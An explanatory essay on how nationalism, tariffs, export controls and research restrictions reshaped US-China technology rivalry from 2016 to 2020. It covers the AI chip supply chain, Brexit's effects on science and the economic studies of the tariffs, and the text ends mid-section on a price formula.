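# Nationalism, trade restriction and US-China rivalry in technology: what the years 2016 to 2020 show, and what followed for AI

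## The terms, the technology and how effects are measured

Between 2016 and 2020, governments that had long favoured open trade and open science began to restrict both, and the United States and China began to treat technology as a contest between states. The United States taxed Chinese imports, cut some Chinese companies off from American chips and software, investigated scientists with ties to China and shortened some student visas. China retaliated with tariffs and spent heavily on replacing foreign suppliers. Artificial intelligence was a side issue at first. It became more important because the most capable AI systems run on chips that very few companies can make, nearly all of them in the United States or places friendly to it.

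Economists have since tried to work out how the restrictions affected trade, firms and science. They disagree on the main question, whether cutting off a rival slows its progress or speeds it up. Much of the disagreement stems from who makes which part of a chip and which effects a statistical comparison can separate.

### The terms

Nationalism is the belief that the interests of one's own nation come first in politics. Populism is the view that politics is a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and populists claim to speak for the people. Techno-nationalism is the view that a country's security and standing depend on its own firms and scientists leading in key technologies, and the policies based on that view. A trade restriction is any government measure that makes buying or selling across a border more expensive, slower or illegal. Great-power rivalry is the contest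 between the strongest states, in which each sees the other's gain as its own loss.

These five phenomena can occur separately, though they appeared together in Washington after 2016 and are easily mistaken for one thing. The Scottish National Party wants an independent state inside the European single market, so its nationalism favours more trade. Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement of 2011, was populist but opposed bankers rather than foreigners. France launched its Plan Calcul in 1966 to build a national computer industry that could catch up with firms in the United States, an ally. The EU's privacy law lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protections the EU judges adequate (fifteen in 2024). Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, counts this as a rule that can distort trade although its purpose is privacy. Before 1914,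 Britain raced Germany to build battleships while keeping its market open to German goods.

Techno-nationalism builds on an older body of thought, economic nationalism. Levi-Faur (2001), in *Economic nationalism*, describes it as one of the three main schools of political economy, beside liberalism and socialism, and the one that scholars neglected after the Second World War. Reinert (2025), in *Industrial Policy and National Security*, argues that it has since gone from antiquated ideology to mainstream status, and finds it ironic that the American government, which did so much to build the rules-based trading system, has been a leading player in the change. Economic nationalists do not necessarily want closed borders. An essay in The American Prospect argued for an "outward-looking economic nationalism", against both those who blamed foreigners for lost market share and those who wanted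 government to stay out altogether. The mood was different in the late 2010s, when Manning (2019), in *Techno-Nationalism vs. the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, saw a world "sliding from globalism into techno-nationalism".

### What AI takes from abroad

Advanced AI needs researchers and their ideas, compute (the processing power that trains and runs a model), data, and a lot of money. All of these cross borders, but in different ways.

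People and ideas move most freely. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a third of the visa holders in American science and engineering doctoral programmes come from China, and that about a quarter of US-based papers in those fields have at least one author in China. Capital moves almost as easily. The United States has the largest share of the world's venture investment in AI, but Aaronson also reports a Saudi plan of March 2024 to put $40 billion into AI developers at home and abroad. Advanced chips are the easiest thing for a government to withhold from a rival in AI, because they are made in a handful of factories with machines from a handful of suppliers, whereas a published idea is hard to call back.

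### How an AI chip is made

Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021) write in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* that a single chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings before it reaches a customer.

Making a chip starts with design. Engineers specify what the chip must do, plan how its components connect, turn that plan into a physical layout and check that the result will work as intended. Until the 1970s they drew the layout by hand. Chips now hold billions of transistors, so designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license reusable blocks of other firms' designs, called core IP. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, does not manufacture them itself. It pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

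The foundry builds circuits on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, in layers, sometimes dozens of them. For each layer, a machine deposits a film of material and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, the photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves the photoresist along the pattern. Etching tools carve that pattern into the film underneath. The foundry then cleans and polishes the wafer and starts the next layer.

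Foundries buy these machines from specialist equipment makers, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are much harder to replace than the rest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, notes that a factory needs EUV lithography to make chips of the 5-nanometre generation and finer, which include the leading AI chips. Tung (2026) points out in *Taiwan at the Core* that ASML, a Dutch company, is the world's only supplier of EUV machines. Japanese firms hold a similar position in the photoresists used with them.

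A fast processor sits idle for part of the time if data reach it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) lists only three producers, SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) reports that SK hynix still led in August 2026 and that Samsung was gaining fast.

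Packaging is the last step. In ordinary packaging, a plant cuts up the wafer, mounts each chip on a frame with wires and seals it in a case. This work is labour-intensive and has the lowest barriers to entry in the industry. AI chips need a harder method because conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer of wiring, a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

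The table below lists the leaders at each step. Two of its sources have a stake in the subject. Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues (2024) wrote *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* for the American chip industry's trade association, and Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore. The HBM figure comes from SK hynix, which quotes the research firm Counterpoint about its own position.

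| Step | Who leads | Size of the lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of logic chips (processors) | United States | 65% of value added, 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Design software | United States | 96% of the market, 2019 | Khan and colleagues |
| Manufacturing equipment | United States, Netherlands, Japan | 44%, 28% and 24% of the ten largest suppliers' sales, third quarter of 2025 | Tung |
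| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | TSMC makes about 90% | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | SK hynix alone shipped 62%, second quarter of 2025 | SK hynix |
| Ordinary assembly, testing and packaging | China, Taiwan | 30% and 28% of capacity, 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |

Shares like these depend heavily on the method of counting. Khan and colleagues sort factories by the owner's home country, which gives the United States 33 per cent of fabrication in 2019 and China 7 per cent. Varadarajan and colleagues sort them by location, which gives the United States 10 per cent in 2022 and China 24 per cent. China did build factories in those three years, but much of the difference comes from the change of method. Samsung's big memory plant in Xi'an, for example, counts as Korean under the first method and Chinese under the second. Sales are a third measure.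 American firms took 53.4 per cent of the world's chip revenue in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* by LaRocca (2026), who works for the same trade association.

The kind of chip matters as much. In September 2025 China had the most capacity of any economy for older logic chips, at 4.2 million wafers a month in the OECD data. For logic chips finer than 20 nanometres it had 0.39 million, against Taiwan's 1.55 million. The OECD also found that a plant set up for analog or power chips cannot make advanced processors or memory. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about AI from a figure for China's share of all chipmaking, even if the figure is accurate.

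The input in shortest supply also changes over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025. Then TSMC expanded its packaging lines and memory became the constraint, which Epoch AI expects to last through 2027. A restriction designed around one input can therefore end up targeting something that is no longer scarce.

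### The instruments

A tariff is a tax on imports. The importer pays it at the border and passes on as much of the cost as customers will bear. An export control forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. The American system includes the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may receive controlled items only under licence, and the foreign direct product rule, which extends the controls to goods that foreigners make with American technology. A tariff makes trade more expensive but leaves it legal, while the refusal of a licence can stop it outright.

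Investment screening lets a government review and block foreign purchases of domestic companies. Some governments now also screen their own investors' investments abroad. Visa limits restrict who may come to study or work, in which fields or for how long. Research-security rules apply to scientists already at work, typically requiring those with public grants to disclose foreign posts and funding, and can bar some partnerships.

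Unlike the other measures, export controls work only if the target cannot buy the item elsewhere. Khan and colleagues call items "chokepoints" if advanced chipmaking requires them and only the United States and its allies produce them. They listed EUV machines, design software and some photoresists among China's weakest points. For most chokepoints, the United States is not the sole producer, so controls on them need the cooperation of other governments.

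### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a government bars 50 chip designers from buying foreign design software and leaves 50 similar firms alone. The numbers here are invented averages of patents filed per firm per year, for the three years before the ban and the three years after.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred firms | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| Other firms | 18 | 26 | +8 |

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the ban, the barred firms' patenting would have changed by as much as the other firms' did. The other firms gained 8 patents per firm per year, so the barred firms would have gone from 20 to 28. They reached 23, so the estimated effect of the ban is 3 − 8 = −5 patents per firm per year. Comparing only the barred firms before and after the ban would suggest that it did no harm, because their patenting rose.

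Researchers usually get the same number from a regression:

Y = β₁·Treat + β₂·Post + β₃·(Treat × Post) + controls

Y is the outcome, Treat equals 1 for the affected group and Post equals 1 once the measure is in force. The coefficient β₃ is the difference-in-differences. Flynn and colleagues applied this method to about 129,000 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. Treat equals 1 for students whose names an algorithm classed as Chinese, Post equals 1 for those who started in 2016 or later, and Y is whether the student enrolled in the United States. They estimated β₃ at −3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. They also express this as a 15 per cent decline, which sounds larger but is the same estimate divided by the 24 per cent of the whole sample who enrolled in the United States.

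The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the ban, and the second is that the ban doesn't affect the comparison group. If the other 50 firms picked up the barred firms' customers, the estimate exaggerates the damage. Researchers can't check the first assumption directly, because nobody can observe the barred firms in a world without the ban. They can, however, run an event study, which tracks the gap between the groups year by year instead of averaging it over two long periods.

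In the invented example, suppose the barred firms' lead over the others was 2, 2, 2 in the years before the ban and 0, −3, −6 in the years after. The lead changes only after the ban, which looks like an effect. Now suppose the lead was 4, 2, 0 before the ban and 0, −3, −6 after it. The averages are the same, so the table above and the estimate of −5 don't change. But the barred firms were already losing ground by two patents a year, and if that had continued without a ban, their lead would have been −2, −4, −6, slightly worse than what happened. Careful papers therefore test for earlier trends. Passing the test is reassuring but not proof, because a few noisy years can obscure a real trend. In the doctoral data, enrolment by Chinese and other students followed similar paths until 2016 and diverged from then on.

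### Three recurring problems

The tariffs, the new visa limits and the China Initiative (a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage and undisclosed ties to China, which led to prosecutions of academics) all date from 2018, and hostile campaign rhetoric dates from 2016. A comparison of the years before and after therefore captures their combined effect. Flynn and colleagues acknowledge this, describing what they study as a "bundled" treatment of policy, rhetoric and public feeling. The best way to separate the effects is to find people affected by one measure but not another. For example, a visa limit on Chinese citizens cannot directly explain a change among Chinese Americans. Often no such group exists, and a study can then estimate only the effect of the whole package.

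The affected firms and people were also not chosen at random. A government tends to restrict a company because it is large, growing fast or close to the military, and such a company would probably have diverged from its peers anyway. Researchers usually respond by matching, which means comparing each affected firm or scientist with unaffected ones that looked similar beforehand. Matching only accounts for differences that the data record. People can also select themselves into a sample. The doctoral students above come from CVs that researchers chose to post on ORCID, a public register whose users publish more than non-users do. A cross-check offers some reassurance, since the ORCID data and the official figures both show that 83 per cent of Chinese students who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States in 2012 stayed there.

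The 2020 pandemic is the hardest of the three to correct for. It is a confounder, something that affects the outcome at the same time as the policy, so its effect can be mistaken for the policy's. Covid closed laboratories and consulates, while people at home bought more electronics than ever before. According to Tung's figures, the output of Taiwan's chip manufacturers doubled from $47.6 billion in 2019 to $98.1 billion in 2022, then fell to $85.5 billion. Any study of the 2018–2020 restrictions that extends into those years includes this boom and slump in its data. Difference-in-differences would cancel out the pandemic's effect if it were the same for both groups, but China kept its borders nearly closed until January 2023, long after most countries had reopened, so Chinese students and scholars faced obstacles that others did not.

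The pandemic also changed the policies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), a Washington think tank, shortages and price rises sharpened the tension between Washington and Beijing, and American policymakers already nervous about relying on Taiwan saw an urgent need to act. This led to the CHIPS Act, which provided $52.7 billion for the domestic industry. Flynn and colleagues avoid these complications by ending their data in 2019, but this leaves them with only four years of tension to study, all of them before the strictest controls.

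## 2016 and 2017: two votes, a Chinese AI plan and the turn to rivalry

For a generation before 2016, Western governments mostly believed that trade and shared science would draw China closer to them. US President Clinton (2000) set out this argument in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, when he was asking Congress for permanent normal trade relations with China. China was about to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules of most international trade. Clinton expected foreign competition to shrink the state-owned firms that still employed and housed much of urban China. He argued that people who no longer depended on the government for a job or a flat would be harder to control. He also expected cheaper computers and phones to spread information faster than censors could suppress it, and compared the censors' task to nailing "Jell-O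 to the wall".

Clinton did not promise that China would become free overnight. Critics said that trade would strengthen a country that threatened Taiwan and abused its workers. Clinton called these concerns valid but disagreed that China should therefore stay outside. Scientific cooperation rested on the same reasoning and was less disputed. The United States and China had signed a science agreement in 1979, and the EU pooled research money across its member countries.

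### Doubts before 2016

Clinton had already addressed one later complaint in his speech, promising that American companies would be able to sell in China without having to "transfer valuable technology". In several industries, including cars, China admitted foreign manufacturers only if they formed a joint venture with a Chinese company. The Chinese partner learned how the product worked and could later compete with the foreign manufacturer. When it joined the WTO in 2001, China agreed to stop making its approval conditional on such transfers. Foreign companies kept complaining, now about unwritten requests rather than published rules. Such pressure is hard to prove, because a company that complains in public may lose its licence. It is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary bargain in which a firm trades know-how for access to a large market.

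Espionage was a clearer grievance. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking into American companies, and in 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets online. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)*, quote a Justice Department estimate that 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. About 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some link to China. These figures cover only the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they don't measure China's share of all theft.

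In May 2015 China's State Council, its cabinet, published Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country into advanced manufacturing. It covered ten industries, including chips, aircraft and robots. Domestic suppliers were to provide 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. Chinese officials compared the plan to Germany's programme for modernising its factories, but meeting the 2020 and 2025 targets would take customers from foreign suppliers. China now planned to replace many of the imports that Clinton had expected to change the country.

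### Two votes and two blocked purchases

On 23 June 2016, 51.9 per cent of British voters chose to leave the EU. On 8 November Americans elected Donald Trump, who had campaigned against Chinese imports and against trade agreements in general. In January 2017 he withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 12-country trade agreement that Obama had negotiated partly to limit China's influence over the rules of trade in Asia.

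Washington had begun to resist Chinese purchases of chip technology before Trump took office. In May 2016 a Chinese investment fund offered about €670 million for Aixtron, a German company whose machines deposit thin crystal films on wafers. Manufacturers use these films in LEDs and in radar and other military electronics. The German government approved the sale in September but withdrew its approval in October. According to German press reports, it did so after warnings from American intelligence. On 2 December Obama barred the fund from buying Aixtron's American business, and the bid collapsed.

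Lattice, a company in Oregon, designs programmable chips, which customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by Chinese state money, offered $1.3 billion for Lattice. Trump blocked the sale in September 2017, citing the Chinese government's role and the importance of a secure chip supply.

Presidents had formally blocked only two foreign purchases before these, in 1990 and 2012, both also by Chinese-owned buyers. The government intervened more often than the formal orders show, since most buyers withdraw once they expect a refusal. Still, two presidents of different parties had each stopped a chip deal within ten months. Neither company made AI processors, and the concern was with chip technology as a whole.

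### China's AI plan

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and said China must build a "first-mover advantage" in it (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also set targets for three dates.

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
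| 2020 | Keep up with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and a world lead in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 target for the core industry was about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The targets for related industries were very loose, because almost any business that uses AI could count towards them.

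The planners ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, and first in speech and image recognition. But they also listed what it lacked, including original results in basic theory, core algorithms, key equipment and high-end chips. The United States later aimed its controls at the equipment and chips.

The plan could both reassure and alarm a Western reader. The State Council endorsed open-source sharing and Chinese participation in global research. It also wanted civilian and military researchers to share results, so an American university helping a Chinese laboratory might be helping the Chinese army. It acknowledged risks to jobs, privacy and international relations, and wanted China to have its first AI laws and be able to assess AI's security by 2025. In December 2017 the industry ministry followed with a plan for 2018 to 2020 with some measurable targets, according to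 DigiChina's *Translation*.

### Washington gives up on engagement

The same month, the Trump administration's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) rejected the assumption behind two decades of policy, that commerce and membership of international institutions would make rivals trustworthy: "For the most part, this premise turned out to be false." It named China and Russia as challengers to American power. The administration promised to protect American technology from competitors who acquired it unfairly, and said it would consider restricting science students from certain countries. It had already opened an investigation of China's technology practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which became the legal basis for the tariffs of 2018.

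Asia specialists Zack Cooper and Mira Rapp-Hooper welcomed the strategy's view of China in a Texas National Security Review roundtable. They thought the United States might be making a major shift away from the hope that China would become a "responsible stakeholder" in the existing order. The change was smaller than the wording suggests. According to Defense One's *New National Security Strategy Sees Rising Russia, Retreat on 'Democratic Peace'* (2017), the document had much in common with Obama's 2015 strategy, but centred on a Cold War-style idea that Obama had preferred not to declare openly.

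### Brexit and research

Britain and the EU were not military rivals, and most EU members were Britain's NATO allies. Brexit therefore gives some idea of what a nationalist vote does to science when there is no great-power rivalry.

The clearest figures are for the EU's research programmes, Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (from 2021). The data in the table come from the UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024*.

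| UK share of | Peak | Low | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All funding | 16.0% (2015) | 5.8% (2023) | 9.3% |
| European Research Council funding, mostly for individual scientists | 21.9% (2015) | 12.1% (2023) | 14.4% |
| Lead roles in large collaborative projects | 12.4% (2015) | 2.7% (2020) | 5.6% |
| Eligible proposals with a UK applicant | 33.2% (2016) | 19.0% (2023) | 24.1% |

The figures for 2021 to 2023 are not strictly comparable with the rest. The UK was outside the programme in those years, so the statisticians counted money requested in successful proposals rather than signed grants.

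Much of the fall came before any rule had changed. British scientists could apply on full terms until the end of 2020, but the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of science, put the British share of funding at just over 11 per cent in 2018. Chemistry World's *Brexit led to decline in UK participation in EU research programmes* reports that the UK went from first place in submitting proposals in 2014 to fifth in 2020, with no change in success rates. British scientists were probably applying less, or their European colleagues had stopped inviting them to join proposals. It seems unlikely that the EU's evaluators were punishing British applicants.

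The damage was uneven. In Times Higher Education's *UK’s Horizon 2020 funding wins ‘tailed off’ post-Brexit*, Peter Hedges, head of Cambridge's research office, reported "no real evidence of a Brexit impact" on the university's EU grants between 2015 and 2020, but he suspected that less prominent institutions were finding it harder to join large collaborations. The national figures fit this, since the UK's share of lead roles in such projects fell by more than three-quarters and its share of European Research Council money by less than half.

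British companies also worked less with foreign partners after the referendum. Vanino, Douch and Çakmak (2026), in *Political, economic and research disintegration*, compared about 5,000 British patent applicants with about 47,000 in the EU, using difference-in-differences on data from 2012 to 2019. They estimate that the referendum reduced British patenting by about 3 per cent, and that the whole decline came from inventions with foreign partners. The number of inventors per British patent didn't change, but the share of inventors based in the EU fell by about 1.2 percentage points and the share based in the UK rose by about 1.4.

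I would put less weight on two of their other conclusions.

They infer from a 7 per cent fall in citations that British inventions got worse. But their check found that only patents with overseas collaborators cited British work less, while domestic teams cited it as often as before. The fall therefore looks more like a result of broken networks than of worse inventions. They also present their estimates as covering the whole period up to 2019. But their main regression, as they write it, has a separate constant for each organisation in each year, which absorbs any lasting change from one year to the next. Only 2016 has quarters both before and after the vote, so the 3 per cent would mostly describe the first six months after it.

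Co-authorship also shifted, as Oldac and Olivos found in *Reconfiguring UK research collaborations in the post-Brexit era*, a study of more than 85,000 papers from 2010 to 2022. The EU's share of British collaborations fell, while East Asia's rose from 12 per cent before the referendum to 17 per cent in 2022. International papers by UK-based researchers with Chinese funding increased sixfold from the six years before the vote to the six years after. British scientists were working more with China as Washington grew suspicious of such ties.

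Brexit can't explain all of this. Oldac and Olivos had no comparison group, and Chinese science was growing everywhere. Wagner and Cai found that papers with both Chinese and European authors made up a growing share of world output throughout 2016 to 2021. British researchers also became less likely to be first author on international papers, a position that usually goes to whoever led the work, but Oldac (2024) found that this decline had begun earlier.

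Academics moved both into and out of the UK after the Brexit vote. *Increase in Academics Leaving the UK Since Brexit Vote* (Makowski) reports that 500 academics from other EU countries left British posts for university jobs abroad in 2017, up from 340, but this figure leaves out arrivals. *Homecoming After Brexit* (Sanlitürk, Aref and colleagues, 2024) used the addresses on publications to track internationally mobile researchers from 2013 to 2019. After the vote, researchers who had first published in an EU country became about 86 per cent more likely to leave the UK. Those who had first published in the UK became 14 per cent less likely to leave and about 65 per cent more likely to come back. The study found no overall brain drain, but researchers were sorting by origin before any change in the right to live and work across the Channel.

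The UK rejoined the EU's programme as an associate member on 1 January 2024 and had almost 6,000 projects in it two years later, according to *Research and innovation* (Evroux, 2026). Smith's *Rupture to renewal* describes a strong upward trend, though Smith works for Wellcome, a research foundation that had lobbied for the return. The table shows a more modest recovery, with 2024 funding back to roughly its level at the end of Horizon 2020 and far below the peak. British officials have told the European Commission that participation remains weaker in collaborative projects and innovation funding. Individual grants recovered sooner, probably because a scientist can apply for one without persuading partners in several countries that the UK is a safe choice.

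### Populism or rivalry

One account of why governments turned towards restriction starts with voters. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports after 1990. They compared American local labour markets by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. A town that made furniture was far more exposed than one that made aircraft. Imports might also have risen because American demand changed, so they used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise that came from China's growing capacity. In 2013 they attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

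They then studied elections with Kaveh Majlesi and found that areas more exposed to Chinese import competition moved towards the Republicans, a shift that began before 2016. They calculated that if this competition had grown half as much, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. But Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so many other influences could also have been decisive. The political scientist Diana Mutz followed the same voters from 2012 to 2016 and found that a decline in their own finances did little to predict a switch to Trump. Worry about their social group's status and America's place in the world predicted it better.

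Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found a similar pattern in Britain, where regions more exposed to Chinese imports gave more support to Brexit. This strengthens the case that import competition feeds nationalism, but leaving the European Union did nothing to keep Chinese goods out. Economic resentment may make voters want restrictions without determining which country those restrictions target.

The other account starts with China, and its supporters can point to the order of events. Made in China 2025 dates from 2015, the same year the Obama administration put three Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List. Obama blocked the Aixtron purchase before Trump took office, and in January 2017 Obama's science advisers warned that China's industrial policy threatened American chipmakers.

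This account combines two causes, China's conduct and China's rise. If the United States was reacting to conduct such as theft and forced transfers, China could have eased the conflict by changing its behaviour, but no such concession would have been enough if the cause was China's rise. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that the United States was reacting to China's rise. The study tracked monthly patent applications between China and other countries from 2015 to 2020 in about 39,000 technology fields. Tensions had no significant effect overall but a strong negative effect in a limited number of fields, which tended to be those where China had nearly caught up. This evidence is indirect, because a company may stop filing patents abroad for reasons unrelated to what officials want.

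Joe Biden, who defeated Trump in 2020, kept most of Trump's tariffs on China, raised some of them and extended export controls to whole classes of advanced chips. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, endorsed a policy of "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traces several of the main measures in today's AI rivalry to the Biden years.

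This is strong evidence against the idea that the measures depended on Trump. It is weaker evidence against the China-shock account, because Biden needed votes in the same three states, and opponents could easily have attacked him for removing tariffs on Chinese goods. Measures that fit one account better than the other are more informative. A government concerned only with containing China would have had good reason to stay in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. Trump left it and Biden did not rejoin, which suggests that both feared voters hostile to trade agreements. Rivalry is a much better explanation for the controls on chip exports, which do not protect American factories from Chinese imports and which reduce American companies' sales. Domestic politics probably did more to shape policy on imports, and rivalry did more to shape policy on technology.

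The AI Now Institute identifies a third influence, arguing that since the mid-2010s technology companies have invoked a race with China to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law. That may help explain why the United States regulated AI companies lightly, but it does not explain the chip controls, which Nvidia and the software company Oracle opposed.

Britain's return to Horizon Europe fits this division. The Conservative government, whose party had carried out Brexit, agreed the terms in 2023 after settling a dispute with the EU over trade rules for Northern Ireland. Few voters had objected to joint research, and Britain and the EU were not security rivals. Free movement of people, which many Leave voters had wanted to end, did not return.

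## 2018 to 2020: tariffs and technology supply chains

The Trump administration published the results of its Section 301 investigation on 22 March 2018. Section 301 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, retaliate against foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce. The USTR, Robert Lighthizer, accused China of four such practices. He said it pressured foreign companies to hand over technology through joint-venture rules and licensing reviews, and that its regulations forced American companies to license technology to Chinese partners on worse terms than they could have negotiated freely. He also said it directed and helped Chinese purchases of American technology companies, and hacked into company networks or supported others who did.

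Lighthizer's office estimated the damage at $50 billion a year at least, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions by the Numbers* (2019), and then drew up a list of Chinese goods worth $50 billion. But a 25 per cent tariff on $50 billion of imports costs at most $12.5 billion a year, and importers pay it, not the companies that took the technology. *Trump's Trade War Timeline* (Bown and Kolb, 2018) reports that 95 per cent of the products on the revised list were parts, materials or machinery, used largely by companies in the United States. Most of the targeted imports did not come from Chinese companies, since foreign multinationals also manufacture in China.

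### The tariff rounds

The table gives the value of trade that each government said it was taxing.

| Date | US tariff on Chinese goods | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2018 | 25% on $34 billion | 25% on $34 billion |
| 23 August 2018 | 25% on $16 billion | 25% on $16 billion |
| 24 September 2018 | 10% on $200 billion | 5–10% on $60 billion |
| 10 May 2019 | Rate on the $200 billion raised to 25% | Higher rates on $36 billion of the $60 billion, from 1 June |
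| 1 September 2019 | 15% on $112 billion | First part of new tariffs on $75 billion |
| 14 February 2020 | Rate on the $112 billion cut to 7.5% | Rates on the September 2019 goods halved |

Trump had planned a tariff on another $160 billion of goods, mostly toys and consumer electronics, for 15 December 2019. He dropped it on 13 December, when the two governments announced a deal. By then the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from 2.7 per cent in 2017 to about 19 per cent, and the average Chinese tariff on American goods from 8 to about 21 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018* (2026).

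China bought far less from the United States than it sold there, so it soon ran short of American goods to tax. It hit farm products hardest, with an extra 30 per cent tariff on soybeans by October 2019, and Washington promised American farmers up to $12 billion in compensation. China largely spared American semiconductors, aircraft and jet engines, which its own factories and airlines needed. It also lowered its tariffs on goods from other countries. Bown and Kolb calculate that by June 2019 American exporters faced an average Chinese tariff 14 percentage points higher than their foreign competitors did.

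Washington was less careful with semiconductors, which it included in its August 2018 tariff list. The American chip industry objected that many of the chips affected were its own products. Companies made the wafers in the United States, sent them to China for packaging, and then owed a 25 per cent tariff when they imported the finished chips.

### Phase One

The United States and China signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020. China promised to stop pressuring foreign companies to transfer technology in return for permits or market access. It also promised to buy $200 billion more from the United States over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels. Manufactured goods were to make up $77.7 billion of this, energy $52.4 billion, services $37.9 billion and farm products $32 billion. The agreement did not cover China's industrial subsidies, and most of the tariffs stayed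 in force.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that China missed the purchase target by 60 per cent. Chad Bown, who tracked the purchases month by month, puts the shortfall at about 42 per cent of everything China had promised. By his count, China bought less than two years' worth of goods and services at the 2017 level, and so none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall, but the targets would have been hard to reach anyway.

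In September 2020 a WTO panel ruled that the American tariffs broke WTO rules. The United States appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body could not hear the case because Washington had been blocking the appointment of judges.

### Who paid

Trump often said that China was paying the tariffs. For that to be true of a 25 per cent tariff, Chinese exporters would have had to cut their prices by 20 per cent, so that American buyers paid the same as before. In *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein looked for such cuts by using monthly customs data to compare price changes for imports with and without new tariffs. Prices before duty hardly moved, so American buyers were paying almost the whole tax, about $3.2 billion a month by December 2018. They lost another $1.4 billion a month by switching to more expensive suppliers or buying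 less, which brought the Treasury no revenue.

Pablo Fajgelbaum, Pinelopi Goldberg, Patrick Kennedy and Amit Khandelwal found the same pattern in *The Return to Protectionism* (2020). Imports of the targeted goods fell by about 32 per cent, and American exports that faced retaliation fell by about 10 per cent. They estimated that American buyers of imports lost $51 billion a year. Most of that money went to the government, which collected $34.3 billion in tariffs, and to American producers, who gained $9.4 billion. The net loss was $7.2 billion, or 0.04 per cent of GDP.

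Both studies may understate how much China paid. The yuan lost about 12 per cent against the dollar between April 2018 and September 2019, which can make taxed and untaxed Chinese goods cheaper alike. The studies cannot detect this because they control for anything that affects all of a country's exports at once. The effect was probably modest, because Chinese exporters set most of their prices in dollars and change them slowly.

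The tariffs also failed to bring back factory jobs, at least at first. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce of the Federal Reserve measured how exposed each manufacturing industry was to three effects: protection from foreign competitors, more expensive imported inputs and foreign retaliation. In their 2019 estimates, moving an industry from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to all three reduced its employment by 1.4 per cent. Protection raised employment by 0.3 per cent, but higher input costs lowered it by 1.1 per cent and retaliation by 0.7 per cent (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). These estimates come from comparing industries, so they don't show how many jobs were lost in total.

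### From a component to a server

The September 2018 list included computer parts. Suppose an American company builds a server from $8,000 worth of parts and sells it for $10,000, and that $600 of the parts are Chinese circuit boards, power supplies and fans. (These figures are invented.)

The Chinese exporter keeps its price at $600, in line with the studies above. The American company pays a 25 per cent duty of $150, so its parts now cost $8,150. If it adds only the duty to its price, the server costs $10,150, an increase of 1.5 per cent. If it instead keeps its usual markup of 25 per cent over parts, the server costs $10,187.50, an increase of 1.9 per cent.

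The first result follows from a simple formula:

price increase = (component's share of the price) × (tariff rate) × (share of the tariff passed on)

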